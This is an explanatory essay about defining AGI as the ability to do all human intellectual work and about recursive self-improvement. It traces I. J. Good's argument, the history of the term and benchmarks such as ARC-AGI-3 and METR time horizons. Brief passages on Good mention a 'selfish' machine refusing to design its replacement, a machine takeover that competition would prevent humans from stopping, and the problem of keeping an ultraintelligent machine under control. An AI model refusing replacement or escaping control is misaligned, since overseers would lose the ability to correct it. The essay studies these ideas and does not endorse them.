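# AGI as the ability to do all human intellectual work, and the self-improvement that may follow

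## What the definition says and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI whose abilities are as broad as a human's. Researchers and companies define it in several ways. Under one of the plainest definitions, a system is AGI if it can do every kind of intellectual work that a human can do. Intellectual work is work done by thinking, such as proving a theorem, drafting a contract, reading a medical scan or planning a factory. The definition excludes physical work such as lifting and carrying, so a system without a body can still be AGI.

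Designing AI is intellectual work too, so a system that met the definition could help design better AI. If the better AI then contributes more to the next round of design, the process is called recursive self-improvement. If these rounds make AI capability grow faster and faster, the result is called an intelligence explosion.

The argument from this definition to self-improvement works only if "a human" covers every human, including AI researchers, because most people could not design an AI system. Read this way, the definition sets a high bar, since nobody can do everything that people do. Some common definitions set a lower one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses AGI in one overview to mean AI that automates "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level". A system could meet that definition and still fail at a few occupations, and AI research could be one of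 them.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The inference is several decades older than the term AGI. It comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who worked with the computing pioneer Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, traces Good's interest to early artificial neural networks, which IBM had asked him to assess. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He left open whether this would end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

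The version that later authors quote came six years afterwards, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

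Good attached a condition to that last sentence, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out that people who quote the passage usually drop this condition. It is an odd one, because Good assumed that the builders would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, which helps only if the machine is already willing to cooperate.

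At the end of the paper, Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had guessed 1978. Both dates passed without such a machine. This is stronger evidence against his timing than against his inference, which contains no date, but it is a reason not to repeat his word "unquestionably".

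He also changed his mind about whether an ultraintelligent machine would be good for us. The 1965 paper opens with the statement that human survival depends on building one early. In a biographical note from 1998, which Barrat found among his papers, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping a machine takeover. The note does not retract his prediction of an intelligence explosion.

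### Surpassing humans and matching them

Good's 1965 passage describes a machine that is far better than any human at intellectual work, whereas AGI, defined as the ability to do all human intellectual work, only has to be as good. People often quote the passage as if it were about AGI, but the difference matters for the argument about self-improvement.

A machine that far surpasses every human at designing machines can, by definition, design better ones than humans can. A system that only matches humans can still improve AI, because by definition it can do the work of the human researchers who improve AI every year. But that isn't enough for an explosion, since one more researcher of ordinary human ability would hardly change the pace of a large laboratory. Any acceleration has to come from something the definition leaves out, such as the number, speed or cost of these systems.

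Good touched on the gap between AGI and an ultraintelligent machine when he discussed a remark by the computer scientist B. V. Bowden. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that a machine with a man's intelligence was not worth building, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good cited this as an example of how highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He granted that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, they could make it ultraintelligent at double the cost. He gave no calculation for the doubling, so the paper's account of the gap rests on a guess about cost.

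His 1962 essay is closer to the present-day argument. He imagined engineers who first build a machine with no more mental potential than a small lizard, then spend many times as much on one that matches a human baby. For a small percentage more, they could build a "baby Newton". They would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a much larger and more economical machine. This chain starts from a human level, though an exceptional one. Good was also more open in the essay about how the chain might fail. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely, and he wondered in a note whether a brain with too many neurons would have insuperable problems of organisation.

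Good wrote that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, but its owners could let it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. So from the beginning the idea included both machines that build other machines and machines that change themselves.

### How AGI got its name

In the same year as Good's paper, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* quotes the line as an example of the confidence of the first generation of AI researchers. Simon used human ability as his standard, as most later definitions of AGI do, but he had no special term for such a machine.

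The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper that worried about arms races in which automated factories produce automated weapons. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean AI that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", could gain general knowledge and reason with it, and could be used in almost any part of industry or warfare that would otherwise need a human mind. Such systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

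"Rival or surpass" sets the threshold at matching humans, and Gubrud gave reasons why a machine would soon exceed it. The machine would not tire or take breaks, and it would have direct access to fast calculation and databases. Its owners could make as many copies as manufacturing capacity allowed, without a twenty-year education for each, and set them to work together on one problem. He concluded that to reproduce human intelligence is "probably to surpass human capability". This argument supports the step from AGI to Good's machine better than the guess about double the cost does, because it names properties that computers have and people lack. Gubrud also mentioned that human-level AI systems could work as engineers on their own improvement.

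Gubrud's term did not catch on. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin independently chose the same term in about 2002, when they were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and wanted a less provocative title than "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he asked friends by email and that Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He also had reservations about the name, writing that no real intelligence is totally general because every system is better at some problems than at others. This is awkward for a definition that contains the word "all", but the definition requires only what humans can do, and humans are not totally general either.

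Artificial general intelligence, which had been the title of an edited book, then became a business objective. OpenAI's 2018 Charter made AGI the company's focus and defined it by economically valuable work, a different test from the one used here. According to METR, several other companies have since announced that they intend to build AGI.

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans, or than large human organisations, at nearly all intellectual work. Good's ultraintelligent machine fits this description. A system could be AGI without being superintelligent, and METR's overview describes superintelligence as something that AGI development "could lead to". The intelligence explosion is one proposed route from AGI to superintelligence, so an author who uses "AGI" for both assumes without argument that one leads to the other.

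### How developers build a frontier model

Whether AI could take over the work of improving AI depends on what that work requires. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, lists what a developer needs to make one: large amounts of data, specialised labour and large-scale computing power, or "compute". Acquiring these and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

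The model is a neural network, made up of layers of connected simple processing units. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. During training, the network produces an output for an example, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This repeats across a very large dataset. Nobody writes down the rules that the network ends up following.

People do write the algorithms, which are the design of the network and the procedure that adjusts it. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, which picks out the parts of the input that matter most, such as the words that a sentence's meaning depends on. A better algorithm can reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency, and it is one of the main contributions an AI researcher, human or artificial, could make.

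*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes training as a sequence of sourcing data, pretraining, post-training and integration into a working system. In pretraining, the network learns from web-scale datasets, and this stage often takes the most data and compute. How developers select the data strongly affects what the model can do and how it tends to behave. Post-training then adapts the model further, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematical or programming problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when models are used, and less from making models bigger.

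Developers test ideas in experiments, often on small models, before they commit to an expensive run. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next.

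A finished model is a very large file of weights, so the developer can load it onto many chips and run many copies at once. Training the model is expensive but only has to be done once. Each additional copy then needs only hardware and electricity, whereas each additional human researcher takes decades to train.

| Part of the process | Intellectual work | What thinking alone cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
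| Algorithms | Inventing network designs and training methods; writing and checking code | Trial runs that show whether an idea works |
| Data | Deciding what to collect, filter or generate; writing problems and grading rules | Recordings and measurements of the world |
| Training | Planning the run, finding faults and fixing them | Chips, electricity and the time the run takes |
| Experiments | Choosing a question, designing the test, interpreting the result | Compute and waiting time for each test |
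| Running copies | Writing efficient software; dividing a project among copies | Chips and electricity for every copy |

A system that could do all human intellectual work could do everything in the middle column, which has an entry in every row. The definition does not cover the right-hand column. For example, a system might design a better chip, but a factory would still have to make it.

### What "self-improvement" refers to

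The phrase "recursive self-improvement" suggests a program that rewrites its own code while it runs. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI who popularised the term, had something similar in mind, a "seed AI" that sets off an intelligence explosion by improving itself. Salvaggio, who is sceptical of the whole idea, asks what exactly the "self" is. In current practice, it is the line of models together with the software around them. Copies of one model write code and run experiments, the results go into training the next model, and copies of that model take over the work.

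Authors also disagree on how much of the work AI has to do before the term applies. Anthropic reserves it for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and wrote in 2026 that "we are not there yet" and that such a system was not inevitable. In the broader sense, the term applies once AI helps build better AI, which then contributes more to the next round, even if people still choose the goals. The broader sense is more useful for asking how fast AI could improve, because progress could accelerate well before people stop being involved.

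That leaves two claims to judge. The first is that a particular system meets the definition, which depends only on what the system can do. The second is that an intelligence explosion follows once such a system exists, which also depends on chips, experiments and how hard the next improvement is to find. Either could be true without the other. A system might do everything a human researcher does and still spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish. METR raises the possibility that systems short of AGI will automate a substantial part of AI research and development, in which case the acceleration could begin before any system meets the definition.

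## How to test whether a system can do all human intellectual work

Two testers can look at the same results and disagree about whether a system meets the definition. One may compare the system with an average adult and the other with a leading chemist, or only one may accept answers the system found by searching the internet. Testers should therefore define "human", "all" and "can do" before they run any tests, because afterwards they could easily choose the definitions that suit the results.

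### Choices to make before testing

The most lenient comparison is with the median person. Testers can cheaply recruit an ordinary sample of adults, but they learn little about work from the comparison. As Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?*, employers hire people who specialise in a job rather than picking them at random. METR's definition requires expert-level performance, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre requires more. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, he reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and he compares such a system to a large group of top experts combined. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses large organisations as the standard for superintelligence, so a test for AGI should not require a system to beat one.

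The definition covers the intellectual work of all humans, so the fair comparison is with people who do each kind of work for a living. In most fields, the system only has to match a competent specialist, because a system that drafts contracts as well as an ordinary lawyer can do what lawyers do. AI research needs a higher standard, because the argument about self-improvement concerns the work of people at leading laboratories, and a system that matched an average programmer might not be able to do that work.

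Many authors write "nearly all" or "most" where this definition has "all". Todd quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose standard is matching people in "nearly all of the cognitive things" they do. The looser wording is more practical because nobody can test everything, and it would be odd to deny that a system is AGI because it can't solve one kind of crossword. But whether a system passes then depends on how testers count occupations, and it could pass without being able to do AI research. Requiring "all" avoids the counting and makes a claim of AGI easier to refute, because one genuine exception is enough. The definition must still exclude work valued partly because a person does it, such as certain kinds of art, which Todd also excludes.

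Physical skill is not part of the test. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of tests and criteria, says that the ability to act in the physical world makes a system more general but is not required. Aguirre says that full AGI could do any job that people do mainly by computer or over the phone, which is a usable rule for separating intellectual work from physical work. Under that rule, the test would include reading an X-ray but not setting the bone. It would also include flying a drone from a screen, which Todd listed in 2026 among the things that AI could not do.

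Testers also have to decide whether to measure what a system can do now or what it could learn to do. ARC Prize, which runs a series of AI benchmarks, uses learning as its standard. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it repeats its definition of AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Learning is worth testing because intellectual work keeps changing and research deals with problems that nobody has solved.

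Whether a system qualifies can depend on whether the test counts what it could learn to do or only what it can already do. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compares a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright university graduate. It might have more potential than any human and still lack the experience to run a large company. He thinks it might need as little as six months or as much as 20 years to become competent in a senior role, and that some jobs would take it much longer than others. Such a system would qualify at once if the standard were the ability to learn, but the all-intellectual-work definition requires that it can do the work, so it would not qualify until it had the experience.

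Time, cost and help can change a test result as much as the task does. A commenter on Todd's essay pointed out that a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and more capable still with mathematical software. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, proposes giving human participants the same instructions and tools as the AI system. It gives the example of a test of memory for historical events, which would measure how well the system searches if it could use the internet. The framework also proposes recording speed, because a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Tests should also report cost, because a system could meet the definition while costing a million dollars an hour, and readers would need to know that to judge its effects.

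Human help needs the strictest limit. If a person has to choose every next step, the system is not doing the whole job, and in research, choosing the next step is a large part of the job.

### Universal intelligence, the Levels of AGI and Aguirre's account

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines machine intelligence without reference to humans. It starts from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is any setting that gives the agent observations and rewards and that a computer program could describe.

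Their formula multiplies the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in each environment by a weight, then adds up the results for all environments. The weight is one half raised to the power of the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

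The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The weights also make it difficult to test for human work, because a law firm or a hospital would take a very long program to describe, so an agent's success or failure there would hardly affect its score.

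Testers also cannot calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes a practical test hard to build. Even with an exact score, testers would need to know what score a human gets. The measure is more useful for theory than for deciding whether a particular system is AGI.

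Legg and other Google DeepMind researchers later published a more practical scheme, the Levels of AGI (2023), which classifies a system by how well it performs and by whether it is narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the thresholds for general systems. The lowest level is "Emerging", where the scheme placed the chatbots of about 2024. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" system at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The scheme counted AlphaGo, the program that beat champions at the board game Go, as a narrow Virtuoso.

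This scheme compares systems with humans at several levels of skill, which makes disagreements easier to see. If somebody says that AGI has arrived, we can ask which level they mean. The scheme helps less with defining "all", because its thresholds apply to "most" tasks and it doesn't list those tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also objected to the simple division between narrow and general, and proposed five degrees of generality based on how many kinds of task a system masters.

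Aguirre's full AGI combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, meaning that it works without help or oversight, covers roughly all human intellectual tasks and performs them at expert level or better. A chess program has the autonomy and the skill but falls short because it covers only one task. A chatbot that knows something about every profession also falls short if a person still has to check each answer. Aguirre also requires efficient learning and the ability to apply knowledge in new fields. Of these three accounts, his is closest to the all-intellectual-work definition, but it includes no test questions.

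### The Hendrycks test, step by step

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They supplied questions to test for this by adapting the tests that psychologists give to people.

Hendrycks and colleagues began with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) links their work to a version of the theory with sixteen broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and used the rest to define ten abilities for testing machines, each worth 10% of the total score.

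They then divided each ability into narrower ones and assigned points to each. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction (finding the rule behind a pattern) is worth four points, deduction and understanding what other people believe are worth two each, and planning and adaptation are worth one each. The test for adaptation is a card-sorting task in which the system has to infer the rule from being told "right" or "wrong". To test long-term memory, a user might show the system a draft novel and ask the next day how it ended.

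People give the system the best tests available at the time, grade its answers by hand, and add up the points. Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to rephrase questions in case a developer has trained its model on the originals. A score of 100% would meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, society, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
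| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing clearly | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4% | 4% |
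| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Understanding and producing speech and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The total more than doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but storage, retrieval and speed did not improve. These scores are now out of date, but the test's project page still listed only those two models in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the original table in November. Todd expected a later model, GPT-5.4, to do better with suitable software around it, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%.

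*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, credits the test with using a list of abilities that psychologists had already fixed. A system therefore cannot pass by excelling at a convenient few. But the paper also finds that the definition does not state whether a system may rely on a person's prompts, and treats breadth as covering many areas rather than coping with new conditions.

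The test by Hendrycks and colleagues sets too low a bar for the all-intellectual-work definition. It compares AI with one well-educated person rather than with the combined skills of all such people. The researchers also list "Recursive AI", which could do all of AI research and development alone, as a separate category that might arrive before or after AGI. So by their account, a system could score 100% and still be unable to do an AI researcher's job. The bar is also too high in small ways. For example, one speed task is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds, and a system could fail it and still do all intellectual work.

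### Why an average can hide a failing ability

A system that scores 90% on all ten abilities has the same 90% average as one that scores 100% on nine and zero on long-term memory. But the second system forgets each day's work, so it could not manage a project that depends on what it learned last week. Hendrycks and colleagues warned of almost the same case, a system at 90% overall with no memory storage, and recommended publishing the ten scores along with the total. Reynolds (2025) pointed out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that many models of the time already scored zero on memory storage.

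An ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) recalculated the scores with averages that allow less of this. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a low score pulls down the whole result. The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and inverts the result, lets a low score pull it down further. Fourati's measure covers the range from the ordinary average to the harmonic mean.

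GPT-5 scored 58% on the ordinary average, the figure in the first version of the Hendrycks paper. It scored 24% on Fourati's measure and zero on the harmonic mean. Its geometric mean was 16%, but that figure is unreliable because it depends on how zeros are handled. A single zero would make the whole product zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. A number a hundred times smaller would have given a result of about 10%.

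Fourati also considered the strictest rule, under which the total equals the weakest score. He thought it impractical for tracking progress because the total changes only when the weakest ability improves. The objection is fair for that purpose, but deciding whether a system can do *all* intellectual work requires looking at its weakest ability.

The weakest score still needs interpretation, because systems can often work around a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". A model that misremembers facts can look them up, for example, and one without long-term memory can reread a very long record of earlier work. They consider this inefficient and doubt it will be enough for tasks that build up weeks of context. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, with its built-in tools, since that is what people will use. Theirs is the better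 approach for a definition about work, because it tests whether the system can do the job with the tools it has. Giving the system a three-week project, for example, would show whether an external notebook can make up for poor memory over that time.

Burnell and colleagues replace the single total with a profile of ten faculties, including some that the Hendrycks test covers thinly, such as attention and the ability to judge one's own thinking. Testers compare the system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and report the percentage of people it beats on each faculty. The tasks should be secret, so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent party should check the results. They say that several faculties, including learning, attention and social understanding, still lack good tests.

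They also say that even a system in the 99th percentile on every faculty would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample of people captures everything people can do. A sample of ordinary adults, for example, might include no AI researchers. But a weakness in any one faculty would clearly show that the system lacks human generality.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

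The society, which represents researchers in the field, compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed. These include Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, and a list of ten varied tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage would take success at eight of the tasks as strong evidence of generality. The society concluded that Astra's results were evidence for several of the abilities that researchers associate with general intelligence, but that nobody had directly tested Astra on others. It also found no generally accepted test for AGI.

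OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The lower scores are a reason to look more closely at those kinds of work, but they do not show that Astra is worse at them than people. To make that comparison, testers need the scores of human specialists under the same conditions.

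Within days of the claims, OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. The society pointed out that the discovery is therefore evidence of OpenAI's progress but does not count as one of Astra's abilities. The definition requires one system that can do everything, whereas a claim about "AI" in general can combine the best results of many systems.

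Researchers Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* disagreed about AGI mostly because they used different standards. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general but not very capable. Joscha Bach, another researcher, expects a truly intelligent system to learn from far less data. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, said it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and lacked a creative spark.

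The all-intellectual-work definition requires more than generality, so Agüera y Arcas's argument does not show that a system meets it. Bach's objection does not show that a system fails it, because one that learns inefficiently might still do all the work. Goertzel's complaint is the most relevant of the three because creative research is intellectual work, but one user's impression is weak evidence. The published results did not prove the claims of September 2026. Huang and Brockman may have meant a lower standard, and Astra meets some lower standards.

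### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

People most often cited Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games. A player gets no instructions for a game and has to work out its rules and goal by experiment. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public to set a human baseline, and people can solve every game. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with that baseline.

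Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Astra later scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model, sends the model's moves back and determines what the model can remember between moves.

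Before Astra came out, OpenAI had explained how much this matters in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examined why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so poorly. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long record. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

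ARC Prize's adapted harness for Astra included the same two changes, which probably account for most of the gap. The two headline scores are not a perfect comparison because they come from different settings for how long the model reasons. At the same "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the difference to the software. That is true of the gap between Astra's two scores, but the software cannot fully explain the 99.9%, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of help and reached only 38.3%, although on a different set of games. Human players also remember their plans between moves, so a harness that discards the plans removes something that people keep. The higher score is more relevant for testing what the whole system can do. ARC Prize now publishes both.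 It keeps the standard version because that version treats all companies' models alike, and because it believes that a future AGI should manage with notes it has chosen for itself.

With the adapted harness and reasoning set to the maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, but it cost more than the human testers did. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game they attempted, whereas Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000. Even if that run had covered a hundred games, each would have cost almost $190.

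ARC Prize regards the result as a milestone but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most intellectual work. Because Astra succeeded, learning the rules of a small, unfamiliar world is no longer a possible exception to the claim that it can do everything people can. The games do not test work in which people disagree about the goal or the result takes months to appear.

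### Time horizons

METR's test is closer to ordinary work. It measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete, using the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. Testers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then give the tasks to a model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also by METR, explains that they fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

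In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR has since reported that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Even if a model reached a horizon of a year, it might not be able to do every job for a year. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and a model fails at half the tasks that are as long as its horizon. METR (2026) also warned in January that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require them to work with others. For example, it said, a three-year horizon would not show whether a model could do a three-year job alone or only with regular feedback from a manager, because no task involved repeated exchanges with a person.

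Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* raised a similar doubt when the horizon was about an hour. People were still writing emails themselves, even though most emails take less than an hour to write. This was partly because people underused the AI they had, but Epoch AI thought the main reasons were limits in what the systems could do.

METR's original paper, as quoted in *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, argues that AGI would have an infinite time horizon. If a system can complete every task that human experts can, with at least a 50% chance of success, then no task is too long for it. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, a forum post, questions the assumption that models fail at long tasks because they lack intelligence. Long tasks also have more steps, and each step can go wrong. People abandon or botch long projects too, so a system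 exactly as reliable as a human expert might have a finite horizon.

Even if METR's argument is right, the converse does not follow, and an infinite time horizon would not show human-level intelligence. A system that could complete half of all self-contained software projects, however long they were, would have an infinite horizon on tasks of this kind, but it might still be unable to negotiate a contract or judge which research question is worth asking. Ord is cautious about the growth in time horizons for a related reason. Even if the trend continues perfectly, nobody knows what task length corresponds to AGI. Benchmarks have often revealed another missing ability once AI had mastered the last one, and he sees no way to tell whether there is one more to come or ten.

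### Searching for exceptions

No number of successes can prove that a system can do all intellectual work, because there is always another kind to try, but one lasting failure can disprove it. Todd wrote that leading models could not beat children at Pokémon, but by July 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had completed Pokémon FireRed. The early low scores on ARC-AGI-3 were just as short-lived, and the harness was partly responsible for GPT-5.6 Sol's. A failure therefore counts against a particular system at a particular date, and only after testers have ruled out a fault in the test.

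A practical test of a claim that some system is AGI could go as follows:

1. Write down the choices: which specialists to compare with, where intellectual work ends, and how much time, money and human help to allow.
2. Name one system, including its harness and tools, and do not credit it with results from any other.
3. Look for the work it is most likely to fail at. Good candidates are projects that take months, negotiations with people who want to deceive it, jobs that it has to learn from experience, and original research, including AI research.
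4. Give new, unpublished tasks of these kinds to the system and to human specialists under the same conditions, and have someone other than the developer grade the results.
5. When the system fails where the specialists succeed, change the instructions and the harness, allow it the time that a newcomer would have to learn, and try again.
6. If the failure remains, the system does not meet the all-intellectual-work definition. If a long search by determined sceptics finds no such failure, accept the claim provisionally and publish the list of what they tried.

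## How the definition differs from one based on economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This differs from the all-intellectual-work definition, though many people treat the two as equivalent. A system could meet one and fail the other, and only a system that meets the all-intellectual-work definition is guaranteed to be able to do AI research.

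### The wording of the Charter

Both definitions require autonomy, so a system that needs constant human direction meets neither.

"Outperform" is a stricter requirement than "can do", because a system that only equals a competent lawyer does not outperform the lawyer. The Charter does not say which humans to compare the system with, or whether lower cost counts as better performance. If cost counts, a system that only matches people in quality could still outperform them wherever it costs less than their salaries.

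"Most" is a weaker requirement than "all". It presumably means more than half, but the Charter does not specify whether to count jobs, hours or wages. The choice can change the result, because a country may employ many carers at low pay and a few surgeons at high pay. Whatever the unit, a system can fail at almost half of all work and still be AGI, and the Charter does not restrict which work that is.

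Unlike a definition based on intellectual work, one based on economically valuable work includes paid physical work, such as plumbing and harvesting, but excludes thinking that nobody pays for. Some summaries of OpenAI's definition leave out the physical work. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) describes OpenAI's AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable "cognitive" tasks as well as a human or better. OpenAI's Charter does not mention cognitive tasks, and it requires AI to outperform humans, not just match them.

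An economic definition can also use the word "all". *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) treats AGI as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work with compute. That work includes AI research, since companies pay for it, so a system that met this definition could work on its own successor. The Charter's definition lacks this connection to self-improvement mainly because it says "most".

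### Counting knowledge-work jobs

Some authors leave out physical work by counting only knowledge work, which is paid work that consists mainly of thinking. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Alexander thinks there is a 50% chance of this by 2034. His threshold is higher than "most", but the AI only has to do the jobs, not outperform the people who hold them.

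Readers of Astral Codex Ten had trouble deciding what to count. One asked whether plumbing is knowledge work, since a plumber needs a lot of knowledge but also has to climb under a house. Another asked whether to count types of job or individual positions. One reader thought that Anthropic's model Fable already met the definition, but another disagreed because it still got stuck in loops and wrote nonsense.

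A more serious objection concerns the remaining 10%. One reader expected it to include critical bottlenecks, which would become far more valuable once AI did the rest, so employers would hire more people for them. Something similar happened with calculation and data processing, which were once a large part of knowledge work. Computers took over so much of it that we hardly think of it as work any more. The reader concluded that only 100% is a meaningful threshold.

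Restrepo's model helps to judge this objection by separating bottleneck work from what he calls supplementary work. For output to keep growing without limit, bottleneck work must also expand or become ever more valuable. He suggests that it includes producing energy, moving goods and advancing science. The economy can keep growing even if the amount of supplementary work, such as hospitality or design, stays fixed. If AI could do everything except hospitality, the missing share would hardly matter for growth, but a missing share that included science could hold back everything else. A figure of 90% is therefore not enough to tell how much the remaining work would limit growth.

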